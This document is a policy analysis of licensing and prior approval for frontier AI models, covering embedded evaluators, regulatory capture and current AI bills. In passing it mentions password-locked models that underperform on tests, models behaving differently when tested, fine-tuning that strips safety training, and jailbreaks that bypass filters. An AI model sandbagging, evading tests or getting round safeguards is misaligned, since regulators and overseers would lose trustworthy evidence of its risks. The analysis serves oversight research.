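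Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* describes the terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms.

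| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Material in preset categories, which the company interprets | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
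| Further limits on publication | No company veto | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes about access.

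METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence was missing, but readers can't check that evidence themselves.

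METR has also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

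Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a firm could not lawfully audit it. Anthropic compares the assessors to the examiners whom governments station inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, a power banks don't have over their examiners.

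Most of the complaints at OpenAI are about access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models would act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

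Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is independent in a looser sense. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Safeguards against capture

**Published reasons** let outsiders compare an approver's decisions with its evidence. For decades the FDA published its reviews of drugs it approved but kept most refusal letters secret, which made wrongful refusals hard to detect. In 2015, Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. In 11 cases the company had announced nothing, and in 13 its press release mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. The agency began publishing the letters in bulk in 2025. Publishing matters even more where nobody agrees on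 how to test a product. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control, and argues that they can't develop safety standards from evaluators' opaque judgement.

Judicial review mostly helps applicants. A company can sue over a refusal, but patients seldom know enough to challenge an approval before it harms them, and an incumbent can use a lawsuit to delay a rival. Courts also defer to an agency's findings of fact, so a captured approver can survive review if it documents its decisions well. Courts are better at catching capture when the conflict of interest is obvious, as it was with North Carolina's dentists.

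**Independent funding** has the strongest evidence behind it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of pay. It does suggest that refusing payment, as METR and Transluce have, is only part of the solution while the company still chooses its assessor. With public funding, a legislature that controls an approver's budget can also pressure it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December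 how governments could support assessors' funding, access and independence.

**Cooling-off periods** make officials wait before they work for a company they regulated. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but they can usually advise it behind the scenes. A complete ban on industry jobs for several years would close that gap. It would also discourage experts from joining the approver, which would hurt an agency like the NRC that is already losing experienced staff.

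**More than one approver** helps only if an applicant needs approval from all of them. Suppose two approvers each wrongly approve 5% of harmful products and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, only 0.25% of harmful products are approved, but 19% of good ones are refused. If either is enough, just 1% of good products are refused, but 9.75% of harmful ones are approved, and applicants will look for the more lenient approver. Medical device makers in Europe, for example, can choose among private certifiers.

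A second approver can also correct the first. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and European regulators did so the next day, while the FAA waited until 13 March. But European regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's work when they accepted the MAX, so they had missed the same fault. Two AI approvers that relied on the same redacted report would be no more independent of each other than the European regulators were of the FAA when they accepted the MAX.

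## Whether AI models can be approved like drugs or reactors

Even a regulator immune to capture would need a clearly defined product to judge and tests that reveal its dangers. Drugs and reactors meet both requirements fairly well, but AI models may not.

### What the proposals would forbid

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, developed their idea of "unlawfulness by default" into a licence that depends on what an AI system is for. It would cover uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control, along with AI in products such as cars and medical devices. A company could not sell such a system until it had shown a public authority that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, suitable for its purpose and open to correction. The requirement could start with the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a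 million people. Malgieri and Pasquale cite the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on the companion chatbot Replika. They think the ban was right, but it distressed many users who had come to depend on the chatbot. If the chatbot had been checked before release, the authority would not have had to choose between allowing it and distressing those users.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) focused more on what a model can do than on its intended use. It proposed rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, which might one day evade human control or help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers would need a licence to release such a model widely, and possibly another to develop it. For a release licence, a developer would test the model for dangerous abilities, assess whether people could control it and let outside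 experts examine it. A development licence would require the developer to protect the model against theft and assess the risks before training began. The paper's 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023.

The most detailed scheme is in *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the FAA's process for certifying aircraft designs. It would apply to any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before training, the developer would describe the model, show that its data centre was secure and predict the model's performance at set points during training. The agency could order a pause if the model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training. During training, the developer and the agency would agree on safety requirements and a test for each. The developer would then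 run the tests, and the agency would repeat an unannounced sample of them. Approval would specify where and how the developer could use the model, and any other use would remain illegal. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's safety record within the United States, but the same process certified the 737 MAX, two of which crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable and ask whether AI meets them.

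| Condition | How drug approval meets it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law regulates a particular molecule |
| Identifiable firms | A company puts its name to the application and usually holds the patent |
| Tests that measure the risk | Researchers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur |
| Visible testing | Companies must notify the FDA of human trials, which also involve hospitals and outside scientists |
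| Visible development | A company can hardly sell a new medicine widely without doctors and insurers noticing |
| A supportive industry | There are few enough firms to supervise, and doctors have professional standards of their own |

### A product that keeps changing

A tablet made next year will contain the same molecule as one made today, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI model is easier to change. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a developer can alter these by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of examples. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model a web browser, better planning software or more computing time for each task. Any of these changes may give the system new abilities.

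An approver could easily check whether a developer had changed the model file, but deciding which changes matter is much harder. If every change needed full approval, a developer might have to wait months to fix a dangerous flaw, but if small changes were exempt, they could add up, as they did over generations of artificial hips. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers report safety fixes and, if the changes are significant, repeat some of the tests while the model stays in use. The approver could also compare each new version with the last one it fully examined, rather than the one just before it, so that accumulated small changes would eventually trigger a full review.

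Medical device law offers another solution. Since December 2022, American device makers have been able to get a plan for future changes approved and then make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could similarly get approval to update a model every week within agreed limits. This would work best if the approval covered the whole system, including the model, its tools and the filters that block dangerous requests, and the developer ran that system on its own computers. Approving the weights alone would work poorly, because the same weights can be fairly safe behind good filters and dangerous without them.

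### Weights that nobody can recall

In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find a poisonous sulfanilamide medicine, and they recovered 234 gallons. No agency could recall an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download the weights once the developer publishes them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and anyone who kept a copy can still run it, whatever DeepSeek or a government decides later.

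Users can also remove the safeguards. *Certified Safe* cites research in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model. An approver would therefore need to test both the version the developer planned to publish and the most dangerous version a skilled user could make from it. It should also demand stronger evidence than it would for a model run on the developer's own servers, because the power to withdraw a product lowers the break-even cutoff only if withdrawal works.

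Refusing open release has a drawback, since published weights let outside researchers study a model and let small companies adapt it cheaply. Prior approval can prevent a domestic developer from being the first to publish a dangerous model, but it would have no effect on weights that a foreign company had already published.

### Who would apply

The companies that would need approval for the largest models are easy to identify. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The FDA supervises far more drug companies than that.

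But many other companies build products on those models, and they may change the safeguards or connect a model to tools that its developer never tested. Carpenter and Ezell note that these companies often have less expertise and can't see how the model works inside. They therefore couldn't produce the same evidence as a developer. Doctors are in a similar position when they prescribe a drug off-label, but they can lose their licence or be sued for malpractice. A company that puts a chatbot in its accounting software usually has neither a professional licence nor much experience of judging AI risks.

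### Tests that don't yet measure the risk

The testing condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks, and Carpenter and Ezell call the mismatch between these and AI evaluation perhaps the most important obstacle.

Safety requirements for aircraft and space launches can be exact. An aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after a crash landing, and a laboratory can check that. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a commercial space launch to 0.0001, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a new AI model will help cause a pandemic.

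AI models are difficult to approve partly because testers may not think of the right danger. Carpenter and Ezell mention the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers can check for the dangers they have imagined, but a more capable model may create others. *Certified Safe* adds that dangers can interact, so a model could pass a separate test for each one and still cause harm through a combination.

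Even a familiar danger is hard to measure when people are trying to cause it. Suppose a filter blocks all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 for requests like those. But an attacker will keep rewording a request until one version gets through, and can then share that version with thousands of others. Patients, by contrast, don't look for ways to make a tablet poisonous. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

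Approvers can test whether a model is too weak to be dangerous more easily than they can test whether a capable model is safe. If skilled testers do their best to get useful help with a biological weapon and fail, the approver has decent evidence that the model is safe in that area, whatever its tendencies. That kind of evidence disappears as models improve. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the approver has to judge whether the safeguards will hold and whether the model will act to circumvent them, and researchers have no settled way to measure how likely a model is to do that.

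### Testing that outsiders can't see

A drug company can't secretly run a trial on 3,000 patients, but an AI developer can run 3,000 tests overnight on its own computers and report only the best results. The developer could also submit one model for approval and use another.

Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It gave regulators false explanations until an employee told them the truth in August 2015. *Certified Safe* describes an AI equivalent that researchers have already built, a model that performs badly unless the user enters a password.

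An approver could guard against this by running tests itself, with full access to the model. That would be a large change from current practice. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outside assessors work on terms the companies set. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order ruled out any interpretation that would authorise mandatory licensing. American banks have far more inspectors. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in government agencies.

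This condition is easier to fix than the lack of good tests, because a law can make testing visible, as the 1962 amendments did for drug trials. But drug companies can delay follow-up studies once they have approval. For drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years later. A regulator that approves AI models should therefore get the most important evidence before it decides.

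### Computing power as a perimeter

Frontier developers need huge data centres to train their models, so an approver could probably detect an unlicensed training run of that size. *Certified Safe* treats secret training above its threshold as a fairly easy problem, and the risk that the threshold will stop working as a much more serious one.

Training methods improve, so a given ability takes less computing power each year. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that it describes as the best language model of 2021. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters had beaten Gopher on a widely used test. Suppose approval is required for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ today but half as many each year. In two years it will take 10²⁶, and after that a developer can reach it without approval. The approver could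 halve the threshold every year to keep up, but each cut would bring in more developers, because smaller training runs cost less.

Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little to its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It worked through a problem before answering, and models of this type often do better when they have more time. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, or train a small model on a larger one's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1.

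Even the computing power used in training is difficult to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include what is used to create artificial training data, repeat a failed run or try a technique that didn't help. A legislature can answer each question, but every answer gives developers a way to stay just below the limit.

The loophole-finding model that Liu and colleagues trained shows how much a threshold could miss. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter in use and each token, which is a word or part of one. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, and its developer trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. That comes to

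6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.5 × 10²³

operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The model that found most of the historical loopholes in the experiment would not have needed approval.

A threshold is still an easy way to pick out which models to examine first. It would be more reliable if combined with tests of what smaller models can do, but an approver would then need a way to find out which smaller models to test.

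### Use inside the company

If developers needed a licence only to release a model, they could still use it internally without approval. A company could keep a powerful model to itself and use it to trade on financial markets, write software or speed up its own research, which METR studied at Anthropic. Thieves could also steal the model before release. An unreleased model could therefore do much more harm than an unapproved drug kept in a laboratory.

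A stricter default would follow the reactor statute, which makes even possession unlawful without a licence. Anderljung and colleagues mention two similar rules. Experimental aircraft need special certificates before anyone can fly them, and American laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs must register, follow security rules and accept inspections. For AI, the approving body could examine a developer's security and its plans for internal use before a large training run, and exempt small experiments.

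Enforcement would be difficult. *Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical developer that finishes a supervised training run and secretly copies the model for its own engineers. The training would have been legal, so records of computing power might not reveal the copy. An employee might report it, as happened at Volkswagen, and rewards can encourage people to come forward. The Securities and Exchange Commission had paid whistleblowers more than $1 billion by September 2021.

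### An industry that could support approval

Frontier training is so expensive that there are few developers, which makes supervision easier. These developers also have a reason to stay on good terms with an approver, because new models soon overtake old ones and a developer depends on its next approval much as a drug company does. *Certified Safe* concludes that only extraordinary circumstances would tempt most firms to evade the rules.

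But those circumstances may arise. If a company thought its next model would give it a permanent lead over its rivals, it might care little about the one after that. Cheaper training could also bring in firms that expect to apply only once. AI also lacks many of the institutions that help the FDA, such as a profession that controls how people use the product. Those institutions took most of a century to develop around medicine.

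Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for approving AI might not exist yet, but could develop. The facts of 2026 mostly support this conclusion. The developers are known and few, and a law could make their testing visible. But a statute alone can't produce good tests for catastrophic risk, and no domestic regulator can prevent the release of open weights abroad.

### Arguing a safety case

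The evidence used in reactor licensing may suit AI better than a drug trial. An applicant argues that a design will be safe, as with the AP1000's cooling system, and the NRC then licenses a particular operator to use it at a particular site. British nuclear regulators call such an argument a safety case. *Certified Safe* recommends safety cases for requirements that can't be verified with a single test.

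An AI developer might first claim that nobody can use its model, running on the developer's servers, to make a biological weapon. It would then have to give evidence that its filters catch dangerous requests, that thieves can't copy the weights, and that staff will notice an attack in time to stop it. The approver would examine the evidence for each claim and look for dangers the developer had left out.

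A safety case that depends on many claims needs very strong support for each one. If there are 20 independent claims and the approver is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 82% (0.99²⁰) sure that all of them are true. Backup safeguards make failure less likely. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But the failures are unlikely to be independent if the same AI model runs every filter.

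A safety case has to cover the site and the operator, so one for an AI model would include security, internal use and changes after approval. The approach fits open-weight models poorly, because a developer can't describe the safeguards of everyone who downloads them. A safety case also depends on how well people understand the product. Engineers can calculate how heat moves through a reactor, but nobody can yet work out from a large model's weights what it will do in every situation. Parts of an AI safety case would therefore rest on the same imperfect tests.

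The case also has to stay up to date, as Boeing's early safety analysis of MCAS did not.

### Approving the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, for example with rules for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A legislature can track a company's spending more easily than the technical details of its models, and a high threshold would exempt start-ups.

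They compare AI developers to banks. A drug maker's later conduct doesn't usually make a drug it has already produced more dangerous, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing its money badly. An AI company might likewise create risk by hiring a saboteur or failing to protect a secret method that a hostile government could use to build its own model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge.

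Rules that apply only once a model proves dangerous also give its developer a reason not to look for danger. A spending threshold avoids this because the company falls under the rules regardless of its test results.

Regulating a company doesn't necessarily forbid anything by default, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should require. A legislature could turn their idea into prior approval by forbidding companies above the limit to develop frontier models without a licence, much as a bank needs a charter. The regulator could then examine a company's security, record-keeping and internal use once, rather than for every model.

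A company licence would not cover a smaller firm that found a way to build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion, and a licensed firm could still make one very bad decision. The approver might also hesitate to withdraw a licence from a company whose models thousands of businesses use every day. Combining the two approaches looks stronger than using either alone. Developers would need a licence, plus separate approval for the few releases that would be hard to reverse, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model.

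### Objections to AI licensing

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) whether governments could carry out the usual proposals for regulating AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on their work, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear rules about who must apply and standards for testing, all of which would take months or years to create. At worst, licensing could make the public less safe by holding back useful safety research and leaving the market to a few rich companies.

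The lack of standards is a serious problem for any regime that started tomorrow, but it is also a reason to begin developing them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the United States could inspect and remove drugs for three decades before it required evidence of safety in advance. AI regulators could start with registration and incident reports and learn from them. But a gradual approach assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to recover from. The brief acknowledges that many of its concerns also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing, so those concerns alone don't favour any of these measures over a licence.

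A high threshold for requiring approval and public subsidies could reduce the burden on small firms. Safety researchers could get an exemption like the one for drug trials, although the thalidomide case showed that companies can abuse such an exemption when nobody tracks its use.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, writing for the R Street Institute, also object that AI is useful in every industry and that its risks in transport or policing have little in common with those in music or games. They argue that a single agency judging them all would need the expertise of the whole government and would become a "shadow legislator". They prefer to let existing agencies deal with AI in the fields those agencies already know.

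This objection is stronger against a licence based on uses than against one based on dangerous abilities. Malgieri and Pasquale's approver would have to understand hiring, education and border control, while an approver that asked only whether a model could help make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape control would need a narrower set of experts. Existing agencies usually deal with a finished product or a particular use, so none of them is well placed to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

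Thierer and Chilson also argue that auditing an algorithm is subjective, because people disagree about how to weigh privacy, accuracy and safety. This argument is strong for fairness, where two reasonable auditors could reach opposite conclusions, but weaker for a test of whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. The approver would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but the FDA makes the same kind of judgement when it approves a cancer drug with severe side effects.

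Finally, they expect developers to move to countries with lighter rules. Carpenter and Ezell agree that this could happen, but describe the opposite in medicine, where Europe had weaker drug standards and moved towards the American ones. A drug company needs FDA approval to sell to Americans, wherever its laboratories are. An AI regulator could impose the same condition on foreign companies that sell access to their models, but it would have little power over a company that gave its model weights away.

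## Which AI laws and bills forbid by default

Among China, the European Union and the United States, only China generally requires companies to get official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. The EU sets requirements but lets most developers check their own compliance. The United States has no federal statute specifically on the release of AI models, although its government kept two models off the market for part of June 2026.

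The table covers these regimes and the main American proposals. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December 2026, and any that it doesn't pass by 3 January will lapse when the current Congress ends.

| Measure | Is release or training unlawful until approved? | Who must prove what? | What does silence mean? | Can a developer challenge a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No, review is voluntary | Officials test models that developers share | The developer may release | There is no formal refusal |
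| US export controls on two Anthropic models (12–30 June 2026) | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department | The models stayed offline | Export law excludes most court review |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, 2025) | Release is unlawful until the developer takes part in testing | The government tests, using what the developer hands over | A developer that has complied may release | There is no refusal |
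| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026 text) | No, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model | The Secretary, that catastrophe is imminent | The developer may release, and suspensions lapse | Yes, at a hearing and then in court |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | No, but the government could block a model | Developers might have to show reasonable precautions | The developer may release | Yes, in federal court |
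| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | No | The Commerce Department, to a judge | The developer may release | The judge decides first |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill, December 2026) | Yes, for release | Independent organisations verify the model | Presumably no release | Presumably, in federal court |
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft, December 2026) | Government testing comes before any use, and the Secretary could block release | Models must meet federal safety standards | Presumably the developer waits for the tests | Presumably, in federal court |
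| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Superintelligence is banned, and other advanced AI is paused until a new agency has rules | The new agency would decide | The pause continues | Nobody can approve superintelligence |
| China's generative AI rules (2023) | Yes in practice, for services that could sway the public | The provider, that the service meets security and content rules | The service stays closed to the public | The rules contain no special appeal |
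| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Sale is unlawful until someone assesses the system, usually its provider | The provider, that it meets the Act's requirements | Most providers need no official answer | Yes, against an outside certifier |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | The provider documents the model and, for the largest, its risks | The developer may release | EU courts can review orders and fines |

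### How two models went offline

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

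The order adds that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section and doesn't limit the government's other powers, such as export control, under which officials can require a company to get a licence before it gives technology to foreigners.

The government used that power ten days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Anthropic could comply only by switching both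 models off for all customers. It had released Fable widely that week but limited the more capable Mythos to a small group because of its hacking abilities, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Cyber Security News (2026) traces the order to concerns raised by Amazon executives and NSA reviewers about jailbreaks and diversion of the technology.

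Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That standard is very loose, because another AI developer could not learn from his post what it would have to show, whereas a drug company can look up the seven grounds on which the FDA may refuse its application.

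Anthropic objected that no developer can yet block every jailbreak, so a government that recalled a model over one narrow example would halt almost all new frontier releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because an approver that demands a failure rate of zero will refuse every model. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

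For those 18 days, Anthropic was under prior approval in the strict sense. In his letter ending the episode, Lutnick told the company it no longer needed a licence to export or transfer the models, so it had needed one until then. The regime was in some ways harsher than drug approval. Officials imposed it on one company by letter, without first writing a rule, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face.

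### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

OpenAI, the next company to launch a frontier model, gave a small group of partners a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and said it did so at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the review is voluntary in name only. The government now sets the standard for a frontier model, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can use it. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen the government take its competitor's best models offline. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been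 legitimate. It worries that a president could use the same power in secret, for example by giving one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a model before an election.

Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it. In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, had already listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an unanswered question.

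The claim of de facto licensing is convincing for June, but less certain since. A review is compulsory if a developer that skips it can expect punishment, and the GPT-5.6 case doesn't show whether that was true because OpenAI agreed to wait. The government also never formally refused the model. But an informal scheme, unlike a licensing statute, leaves a company that holds back a model at an official's request with no decision to challenge in court, and leaves outsiders with no official explanation to examine.

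In the autumn, leading developers signed a second voluntary arrangement, a safety accord with the White House. Semafor described it as nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. None of these commitments requires a developer to get anyone's consent before a release.

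### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Senators proposed a licensing regime for AI in 2023. Their framework, published on Sen. Blumenthal's website, would have required companies developing models like GPT-4 to register with an independent body. That body would have licensed only companies that tested their models before release and reported harmful incidents.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is milder. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless they are taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. They would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights on request. The department would try to jailbreak the system as skilled attackers might and then give the developer a formal report.

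The bill reads like a prohibition, much as the old American chemicals law did, but it doesn't require a minimum test result. A developer whose model did terribly in every test would still comply and could release it the next day. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. An official could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, because a developer that ignored a request would fall out of compliance.

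The fine under S. 2938 is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a developer with tens of billions in revenue might treat as a cost of doing business. The bill is better understood as a way to learn what a later regime should require. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

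A deadline can weaken compulsory testing too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations. Whenever CAISI fell behind, models would reach the public without a completed evaluation, much as under deemed approval.

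### Suspending a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would keep the permissive default but give the government a way to interrupt it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

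Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer could release a model without anyone's permission, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, a crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control.

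The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. While that order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

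The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, as OSHA did in the benzene case. If the Secretary does nothing, the model goes back on sale. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but it ordinarily can't challenge a provisional order until a final one follows. The June suspension lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length could begin and end without a court ruling on whether the evidence supported it.

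The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause looks like a response to the June episode, but it may not cover that case. Officials could cite a different ground, such as the diversion of technology to a foreign rival, and argue that the clause doesn't apply.

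The bill deals well with some gaps that have troubled other regimes. Fine-tuning counts towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting training into stages. An emergency order suspending a model also covers later models trained largely on that model's answers, unless the order provides otherwise. But officials can only raise the computing threshold, not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to keep up with more efficient training.

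The bill does require prior approval, but for auditors. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an independent verification organisation that holds a federal licence. To get a licence, the organisation must show that it is independent of the industry and that its methods are adequate. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Verifiers apply the break-even rule by judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer still picks its own verifier, as Gujarat's factories picked their pollution auditors.

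Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new text, unlike the July text, would not override stronger state laws, and that it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Who has to go to court

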